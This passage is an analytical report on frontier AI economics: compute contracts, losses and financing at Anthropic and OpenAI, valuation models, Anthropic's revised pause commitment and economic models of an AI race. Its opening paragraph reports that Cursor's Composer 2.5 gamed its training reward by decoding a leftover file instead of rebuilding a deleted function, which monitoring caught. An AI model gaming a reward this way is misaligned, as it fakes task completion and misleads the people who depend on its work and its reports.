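Many narrow products probably carry less risk per use. A model that only sorts customer emails, and cannot browse the web or run programs, has few ways to do harm. The product's limits matter more than the model's, because a specialised product may contain a very capable general model. During training, Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 found ways to get the reward without doing the intended work. In one task, it was supposed to rebuild a deleted function, but it decoded a leftover file to recover part of the missing code. Cursor caught this with monitoring software. Skills like these are also useful in a cyberattack, even if the model is meant for a narrow purpose.

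Further training can also damage the original developer's safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that this can happen even with ordinary, harmless training data. A company that adapts an open model therefore has to test it again, and one that uses a router has to test every model the router can choose.

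Total risk can rise even when the risk per use falls. If cheaper models halve the risk of each request but a company makes 9.4 times as many requests, as Uber did, the total risk is 4.7 times as high.

Narrower products alone also do not reduce investment in frontier models. In the example bill, the frontier developer loses the easy work and keeps only the work that cheap models cannot yet do. It has less money for research, but improving its models becomes its main way to keep the customer. Investors who expect a large market for harder work can cover the lost revenue. Cheap and specialised models would slow frontier development only if they also made those investors doubt that enough customers would ever pay for the next advance.

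## OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute contracts and the growth they require

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to buy far more computing power than their current sales could pay for. Fast revenue growth made large sales forecasts believable. Investors and lenders provided money based on those forecasts, and the companies signed long contracts with suppliers of chips and data centres. Both companies now need their sales to grow as forecast so that they can pay the suppliers.

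### How a forecast becomes an obligation

Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2025, when Claude Code attracted more users than the company could serve. It limited free use and raised some prices, then signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers and former cryptocurrency miners, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company's future computing needs formed a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that a mistake was hard to avoid.

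He has to guess because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. For example, if it spends less with Google than it promised, it owes Google the difference.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and expects to earn $40 billion in two years. It plans to spend half its revenue on computing, so it signs a take-or-pay contract for $20 billion a year. If revenue reaches only $25 billion, the company has $5 billion left for everything else, even though its revenue has grown by 150% in two years.

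Fixed payments also make research cheaper when a developer has more chips than its customers need. The developer owes the same amount whether or not it uses the spare chips, and running experiments on them doesn't reduce sales, as it would if customers wanted every chip. A developer that overestimates demand therefore has a lot of cheap computing for research, as long as it can pay its bills.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

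Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $895.4 billion. The lowest is Fortune's, cited in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a confidential draft of the prospectus. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* also describes a confidential draft, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains an estimate by MarketWatch.

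| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years | UA.News |
| About $450 billion | Non-cancellable cloud agreements over seven to ten years | Asianet Newsable |
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six suppliers over about a decade, including deals Anthropic can cancel | Reuters |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
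| Over $600 billion | All cloud and computing commitments in the draft, before up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Asianet Newsable |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch's sum of firm commitments and possible spending | IBTimes UK |
| $895.4 billion | Computing and chip deals through 2045, from the updated prospectus | Muppidi and Huang |

According to Reuters, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip supplier Broadcom account for $413.7 billion of the $518 billion, or 80%, and Anthropic can cancel almost none of that. Most of the rest was up to $84.5 billion for xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Anthropic could cancel most of that with 90 days' notice.

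Some of the increase since September reflects new deals. By early November, Anthropic's commitments to Google, Microsoft and SpaceX had grown by about $60 billion. Muppidi and Huang write that Anthropic largely cannot back out of the $895.4 billion. But $120.5 billion of that is committed to SpaceX, so if the notice period still applies, at least 13% of the total is fairly flexible.

Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio, it would need about $214 billion in annual revenue, or 2.6 times its October run rate. Investors have reportedly seen a company forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which roughly matches the revenue needed.

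OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so its contracts are harder to add up. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and he expected its revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

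### Losses and cash

OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, when its revenue was $10 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109% because revenue grew faster than costs. The loss figure excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, if Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд* relays the *Wall Street Journal* correctly.

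Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was only $567 million. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financing instruments, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become more valuable and Anthropic records the increase as a loss without paying any cash.

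Anthropic also still has most of the money it has raised. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. This is a lot for a company that nearly breaks even, but it would pay for only about 17 months of the five largest deals at full cost.

OpenAI depends more on new investment. It told investors to expect a cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Investors committed $122 billion in March, which covers less than half of that deficit. In September, OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November it had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round that might reach $20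 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*. The $11 billion would cover about three months of operating losses.

### Loans that cost more if revenue disappoints

Some of Anthropic's financing depends directly on growth. Under an agreement from March 2026, it can pay Broadcom for leased equipment with up to $42 billion in convertible notes. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost another $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt.

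Suppliers also help Anthropic borrow from others. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and if the sale raises less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the lenders to $29 billion, and they would lose the remaining $11 billion.

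Amazon has given Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google and the chipmaker AMD have similar arrangements. The suppliers profit when Anthropic buys more, so they have reason to lend even when an independent bank would hesitate. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that such guarantees protect individual lenders but may concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

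### How the companies divide their computing power

The contracts cover computing for both research and customer use, and a company can move much of its capacity between the two uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users, so research and training took nearly three quarters of the total. The estimate relies on documents OpenAI showed investors that September, with projections for the rest of the year, and leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

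In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Serving customers took a larger share than before, but total capacity tripled during the year, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, so research still got more computing. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and training spending for 2025 at about $9 billion, 80% more than in 2024. Most of the 2024 research spending went into experiments rather than the final training runs that produced released models.

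Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access accounted for up to 7%. At least 66%, or $5.9 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

Anthropic did this even though, as it told investors, customers had consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. Each dollar it spent serving customers brought in an average of $6.80 in revenue, so shifting some research computing to serving them would probably have raised sales immediately. Additional spending might have earned less per dollar, and internal use includes Claude writing Anthropic's own code. Still, this is strong evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up current sales to build better models.

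On the prospectus's figures, inference cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue, whereas aicentral had reported more than half for both companies. With an 85% margin, the $3 billion model in the first section's break-even example would need $10.6 billion of extra annualised revenue instead of $18 billion. The 15% figure depends on how Anthropic divides shared computing costs between serving and research, which it doesn't disclose. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate Anthropic's gross margin at about 44%.

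### Peterson's calculation

Peterson asked how much revenue the two companies would need in ten years to justify what investors had paid for them. He used OpenAI's value of $852 billion from March 2026 and Anthropic's value of $965 billion from May. His formula adds up the cash each business would generate, counting later cash for less:

λP = Σ [R₀ × (R₁₀ ÷ R₀)^(t/10) × mₜ ÷ (1 + r)^t] + q × R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^10]

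The sum runs over years 1 to 10, and the last part covers every year after that. The terms are:

- P is the value investors put on the company, and λ is the fraction of it that the business has to justify.
- R₀ is annualised revenue at the start, $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. R₁₀ is revenue in year ten, the unknown. Revenue grows by the same percentage every year in between.
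- mₜ is the cash margin in year t, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment, including research and training.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand.
- g is yearly growth after year ten, and q scales the value of those later years up or down.

In the reference case, the discount rate is 15%, later growth is 2%, and the margin starts at −10% and rises in a straight line to 25%. Both λ and q equal 1. OpenAI then needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion. Putting OpenAI's numbers into the formula gives the following path, in billions of dollars:

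| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash generated | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | −6.5% | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 178 | 7.5% | 13 | 7 |
| 7 | 397 | 14.5% | 58 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,321 | 25% | 330 | 82 |
| All later years | – | 25% | – | 641 |

About three quarters of OpenAI's value comes from cash it would generate after 2036. Investors therefore have to believe the company will grow by 49% a year for ten years and then stay highly profitable for a long time. For Anthropic, the required growth is 41% a year.

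Both companies were growing faster than this in 2026, but a strong start helps surprisingly little. Doubling the starting revenue reduces the year-ten requirement by only 2% to 3%, because most of the value comes so much later. Other assumptions matter far more (year-ten revenue in trillions of dollars):

| Change from the reference case | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.47 |
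| Discount rate of 10% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Final margin of 40% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Discount rate of 10% and final margin of 40% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Cash losses for five years, then none in year six | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Cash after year ten worth half as much | 2.17 | 2.39 |
| Business has to justify only 75% of the price | 0.98 | 1.09 |

The discount rate has such a large effect because a higher rate makes distant cash worth less today. For each dollar of cash generated in year ten, the implied later cash is worth $1.94 today at a 15% rate and $4.92 at 10%.

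A 10% rate and a 40% margin lower the requirements to $347 billion and $386 billion, but both assumptions look generous. Mowshowitz reported that some of Anthropic's riskier debt yielded around 8.5%. Shareholders get paid only after lenders do, so they would normally want a considerably higher return. On a roughly comparable measure, Peterson calculated cash margins of 34.5% at the software company ServiceNow and 15.6% at the consultancy Accenture.

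The reference case is also generous in assuming that OpenAI loses only about $2 billion of cash in the first year. When Peterson spread the projected $278 billion deficit over the first five years, OpenAI's requirement rose to $1.63 trillion.

The companies' values have risen since the funding rounds he studied. He tested a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic, close to its market value when trading began in November. By his formula, that value requires revenue of $3.12 trillion in the reference setting and $820 billion in the easier one. A value of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI requires $1.96 trillion and $516 billion, respectively.

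### Could today's products earn that much?

Subscriptions could supply only a small part of these sums. Peterson imagined OpenAI with 200 million consumer subscribers and 100 million business seats, three times as many paying users as it had in December 2026. At roughly current prices, these subscriptions would bring in $52.8 billion a year, or 4% of the reference requirement and 15% of the easier requirement. Companies that pay by use would have to provide nearly all the rest.

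The market would also have to grow a great deal. At the spring valuations, the two companies together would need 2036 revenue of $2.79 trillion in the reference case and $733 billion in the easier case. If the world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services that year, those amounts would be 56% and 15% of the total. The research firm Gartner forecast about $1 trillion of such spending for 2026, though it used somewhat different categories.

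At the end of 2025, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $20 billion and 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, revenue of $1.32 trillion would take about 125 gigawatts, and $347 billion would take about 33. Revenue per gigawatt can rise if chips and software become more efficient, or if the same computing does more valuable work. Anthropic seems to have earned roughly twice as much per gigawatt in the autumn of 2026. Competition would probably force developers to pass much of any efficiency gain on to customers, which would leave more valuable work as the better way to reach such revenue.

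AI developers could also earn money in other ways. OpenAI has proposed taking a share of what customers gain from its models, and it has minority or majority stakes in some service companies. Accenture, one of the largest service companies, generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what OpenAI needs in year ten. Royalties on new drugs or materials might bring in more, but a developer has to secure a share first. For example, GPT-5 proposed experiments that helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the production cost of one protein by 40%. Ginkgo sells the product, and the public terms don't include a share for OpenAI.

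Using a different method, PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%, to support a $965 billion valuation. In Peterson's easier case, Anthropic has until 2036 to reach a similar level.

The easier case requires growth of 31% a year for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic, which better versions of today's coding tools and assistants could plausibly support. The reference case is very hard to reach unless AI takes over a large part of professional work, which current systems cannot do reliably. Investors who demand a 15% return are therefore, in effect, betting on much more capable systems.

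### Laboratories as options on general AI

Some investors do think of it that way. They see a frontier laboratory as an option, a limited stake in something that will probably disappoint but could pay off enormously. The payoff would come from general AI, often called AGI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A simple version of the reasoning is:

value today = (1 − p) × value without general AI + p × value with general AI

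Here p is the probability that the company builds general AI and profits from it. Suppose OpenAI would be worth $5 trillion if it succeeds and $400 billion if it doesn't. A probability of about 10% would then justify a price of $852 billion.

If investors reason like this, a company's valuation depends less on its revenue than on its chance of a breakthrough. A company that stopped training new models could keep all its customers and still have its valuation fall from $852 billion to $400 billion. It would also find it harder to raise money. Developers would therefore have to keep pursuing general AI even when their products sell well.

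The option view is also troubling for safety, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while a dangerous system could harm everyone. Mowshowitz noted that if advanced AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Neither price reflects that outcome, so markets give the company no incentive to avoid it.

It is hard to tell from the price alone how many investors reason this way, because a 5% chance of a company worth $9.4 trillion justifies the same $852 billion. Peterson could not establish their expectations either. He cites a Reuters report that investors were valuing Anthropic on its 2028 revenue forecast, which is a normal way to value a fast-growing company. At a $2 trillion valuation, they were paying about ten times that revenue.

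A term in Amazon's investment in OpenAI would be more direct evidence. According to aicentral, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching general AI. The newsletter cites no contract or filing, so the term is unconfirmed. Even if the report is accurate, it would be weak evidence of how likely Amazon thinks general AI is, because a share listing would also meet the condition. A listing is a much easier way for OpenAI to get the money, and it plans to list in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

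### Ways to meet the contracts without better models

A company with too much computing power could rent it to others. Matsuoka says xAI leased an entire data centre, with more than 200,000 chips, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. Meta is also setting up a business to rent out capacity. xAI and Meta bought chips to train their own models, and they can now earn money from those chips even if the models sell poorly.

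This works best while chips are scarce. If AI sales disappointed across the industry, many companies would try to rent out capacity at once and rents would fall. Matsuoka considers data centres due in 2028 and 2029 the most exposed, and much of the extra capacity Anthropic has reserved starts in 2028 or later. Anthropic's leased Google chips could be particularly hard to rent out. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that fewer customers can use Google's chips than Nvidia's.

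Anthropic could also give more of its computing to customers without improving its models. The extra computing would have sold easily in 2026, because customers were waiting for it. Later, Anthropic might have to cut prices to sell it all, and the short-run estimate for open models on OpenRouter implies that halving prices raises revenue by only about 7%. A company whose contracts double its computing bill therefore needs new demand, which could come from more customers, new applications or better models.

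In mid-2026 Anthropic had enough cash to survive the next year without rapid growth, so financial pressure alone cannot explain why it trained new models so quickly. That pressure increases as suppliers deliver the computing capacity it has ordered. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027.

A shortage of money could slow both companies. Anthropic has warned that it may need more financing sooner than it expected, and OpenAI's latest round raised less money, at a lower valuation, than it first sought. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an August 2026 study of Anthropic that found financing unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, said in September that the industry was short of electricity and labour. If money ran short, Anthropic could quickly end flexible contracts such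 as its SpaceX deals, but it would still owe Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom.

The contracts also affect what it costs to slow down for safety. Suppose Anthropic receives all the computing capacity in the five largest deals, at $103 billion a year, and uses two thirds of it for research and training. If it stopped that work for a month and left the machines idle, it would still pay about $5.7 billion for them. If customers were waiting for capacity, it could sell them the computing instead and might earn more that month. Stopping therefore costs least during a shortage like the one in 2026, and will cost more if the new data centres open before there are enough customers to use them.

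## Anthropic's changed pause commitment and economic models of an AI race

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. Its sales that year were $41 million, so the promise put little revenue at risk. In February 2026, when its revenue run rate was $14 billion, Anthropic replaced the promise with a much narrower one, saying that a single developer could not keep the whole industry safe. Economists have modeled the same problem as a race between firms, and their models help distinguish the pressure created by the size of the prize from the pressure created by rivals.

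### The promise before and after version 3.0

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose early versions set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. However, a footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world.

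Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for all developers. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that every developer of a model that could automate AI research be able to stop even the best-resourced states from stealing the model. Anthropic's own commitments for such a model include ambitious security research, thorough logs of its AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour and published risk reports with outside review, but it could meet all of them without reaching the recommended level of security.

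An appendix contains what remains of the promise to pause:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
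| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe. Under the first commitment it would stop, but it could start again once its rivals caught up after about four months, with two months of safety work left. Neither promise to delay applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

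Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and said this had also been true under version 3.0. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. This states an intention but leaves the decision to Anthropic.

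The revisions also changed the meaning of "highly capable". In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, if more computing and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective.

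In November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its definition of dramatically faster progress. It would still struggle to show that no competitor was close behind. In October, Moonshot's and OpenAI's best models scored only a few points below Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. The index does not measure the ability to automate research, but the scores are little evidence of a lead large enough to trigger the first commitment.

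Some of the changes make it harder for managers to go ahead with a risky model. If Anthropic justifies continuing largely by arguing that rivals create similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost.

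If one company pauses alone, the effect on safety depends on how its rivals react. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build the first very powerful system. The careful company's system would fail 10% of the time and the other two companies' systems 25% of the time, so the overall risk is 20%. If the careful company drops out and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 25%. But if the other two then hurry less and their failure rate falls below 20%, the overall risk is lower than before the pause. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if Anthropic is considerably more careful than its rivals and they don't slow down much when it pauses.

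According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI developer's safety promises are worth anything. Their complaint has force because the collective problem was already obvious in 2023. If Anthropic meant to pause only when competitors behaved well, it could have written that at the start. The 2024 footnote weakens the complaint a little, but an exception for a serious emergency gives Anthropic much less latitude than a policy that requires it to delay in only two situations.

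Anthropic also changed its commitment just as the policy, which had been easy to follow for two years, was becoming demanding. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, though it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to escape its obligations.

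### Why more firms can mean less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first, which brings a large reward, while putting more into safety delays its AGI but lowers the risk of a catastrophe ("doom" in the model). A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

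When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. A firm's own caution matters less when a rival will probably win, because any system that fails will probably be the rival's. This shift toward speed happens even if the industry's total resources stay the same, so splitting one large developer into several smaller ones makes the race faster and more dangerous.

When more than a certain number of firms are racing, they keep going even though reaching general intelligence would, on average, leave them worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

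The model also applies to revenue growth, because a company with more revenue has more resources. In the model, extra resources for each firm always bring general intelligence sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also lower the chance of catastrophe once a firm builds it, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but above the critical number of firms they raise that chance. Nobody knows the critical number for real AI companies, because it depends on how much they value winning and fear a catastrophe.

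### A worked contest

A much simpler contest illustrates how these forces interact. It is not the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues or of any other paper mentioned here.

Each of n identical firms puts a share s of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed. The winner's system fails with probability s, so a winner that put 20% of its effort into speed has a 20% chance of failure. A safe win pays the winner V. A failure costs every firm D. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore:

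payoff = chance of winning × (1 − own s) × V − chance that the winner's system fails × D

If firm i chooses sᵢ and S is the total of all the firms' choices, this becomes:

payoff of firm i = [sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)V − D × (sum of every firm's s²)] ÷ S

Each firm adds speed until a little more would no longer raise its payoff. To find that point, set the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero and then give every firm the same s:

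s = (n − 1)V ÷ [(2n − 1)V + nD]

The table sets D at 100. With two firms and V equal to D, each firm puts 0.20 of its effort into speed. If V triples to 3D, the share rises to about 0.27. Since the firms are identical, this share is also the probability of failure.

| Firms | Speed share when V = 100 | Expected payoff per firm when V = 100 | Speed share when V = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.27 |
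| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.27 | −9 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.31 | −24 | 0.40 |

With four firms, each expects to lose 9, but a firm that quits expects to lose 25. The remaining three each choose 0.25, so the firm that quit has a 25% chance of losing 100 and no chance of winning the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* has a similar result, except that in the paper reaching general intelligence itself has a negative value on average, while here taking part in the race does.

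Tripling the prize has a moderate effect because the winner also loses the prize in a disaster. Only the ratio of V to D matters, so tripling both changes nothing. Revenue growth therefore makes firms race harder only if it raises the value of winning proportionally more than it raises what they would lose in a disaster. A company worth $2 trillion has a lot to lose, but D excludes losses to people outside the company unless a court or government makes the company pay for them.

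The contest leaves out time, so going slowly costs nothing and somebody always wins. A real developer has to pay its staff and suppliers while it waits. In the contest, effort spent on safety can't be spent on speed, although a real developer's work on making an AI model reliable may improve both. The firms are identical, choose only once, learn nothing from one another and have no existing customers. Having to defend existing sales, as in the break-even example, would give them another reason to hurry.

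### Slowing down alone or together

The same contest shows why a company might support a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. With two firms and V and D both at 100, the results are:

| Choices | Chance of failure | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.20 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| First slows to 0.10, second stays at 0.20 | 17% | 13 | 37 |
| First commits to 0.10, second responds with its best choice, 0.155 | 13% | 22 | 38 |
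| Both at 0.10 | 10% | 35 | 35 |

Both firms do much better if they slow down together. If only one slows, it loses a third of its expected payoff and reduces the danger only slightly. Once both slow to 0.10, either could raise its payoff from 35 to 37 by returning to 0.20, so an agreement needs some way for them to check on each other.

A firm that commits to going slowly ends up slightly better off if the other firm believes the commitment and adjusts. The Harris School article describes a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that competitors slow down in response to a convincing commitment. But the second firm gains more than the first, so each would prefer the other to commit. The commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust. Its rivals knew this long before February 2026, so they had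 little reason to slow down in response to Anthropic's promise.

In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one laboratory's restraint also achieves much less than a rule that binds all laboratories, because rivals slow down only partly. Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months. With a common limit on the share of computing used for capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%.

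These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. His model also leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs and has them race for a prize at the end, so it cannot show what happens when a company earns more during the race.

A joint slowdown could also increase developers' profits. In the earlier example of customers who insist on the best model, releasing a new model every two months cost three times as much a year as releasing one every six months. If all developers agreed to the slower schedule, each could save the difference and keep the same customers. This is one reason to be suspicious when competitors ask for permission to slow down together. The developers would save less if open-model developers stayed outside the agreement and caught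 up.

### What rivals know about each other

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an earlier race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a fixed level of capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of capability and speed wins, and a disaster is more likely the less safety that team kept. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), their central result is that every team can have good reason to cut safety even when the likely result is a disaster in which nobody wins.

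Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about their positions in the race. A team that learns it is slightly behind may take a risk it would otherwise avoid. This seems to be a reason against publishing more about what each laboratory can do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supports more openness. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while the level of AI that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one exceeds that level. If they are equally advanced and only slightly above the safe level, both can pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race. Hidden progress makes such pauses harder to sustain, as Gan notes in his summary of the research.

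The economic models differ because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, while firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to each other. Information makes a one-time gamble more tempting, but when firms interact repeatedly, it lets each see whether the other is keeping to their agreement. AI developers release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is probably closer to their situation. That might change if one developer thought it was about to win the race permanently.

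### Policies that change the incentive

The worked contest gives a rough idea of how strongly different changes affect two firms with V equal to D:

| Change | Speed share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| The prize triples | 0.27 |
| A third firm enters | 0.25 |
| Failure costs each firm twice as much | 0.14 |
| A safe winner gives a quarter of the prize to the loser | 0.13 |
| Each firm dreads the other's safe win as much as it values its own | 0.33 |

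Legal liability raises the cost of failure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability can deter firms from releasing unsafe systems even when the danger is existential. But nobody can collect damages after an existential catastrophe, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Such a scheme would therefore have to make companies pay beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

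Sharing the prize has a surprisingly large effect in the contest because it makes winning less valuable and losing less harmful. Under a proposed windfall clause, a company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. Giving the money to the public would make winning less valuable, and sharing some of it with competitors would also give them less reason to fear losing. Investors who bought Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation were paying for a chance at those profits, so they would have good reason to oppose the clause.

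Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider four kinds of policy: mergers, limits on resources, ways to make commitments credible, and a cautious public developer. All four help in some circumstances. Limiting computing power can backfire when there are only a few firms, because those firms may have less of it left for safety. A public developer that puts safety first could lead private firms to be more careful. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and speed.

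With fewer developers, each would also have more power. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) says he would prefer the leading companies to tie for first place in a highly competitive market. He thinks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI race mainly because each sincerely distrusts the others with very powerful AI, and that money matters less because they already have plenty. If he is right, slower revenue growth would do little to slow them. Distrust could be a strong motive, since in the last row of the table it raises the speed share more than tripling the prize does.

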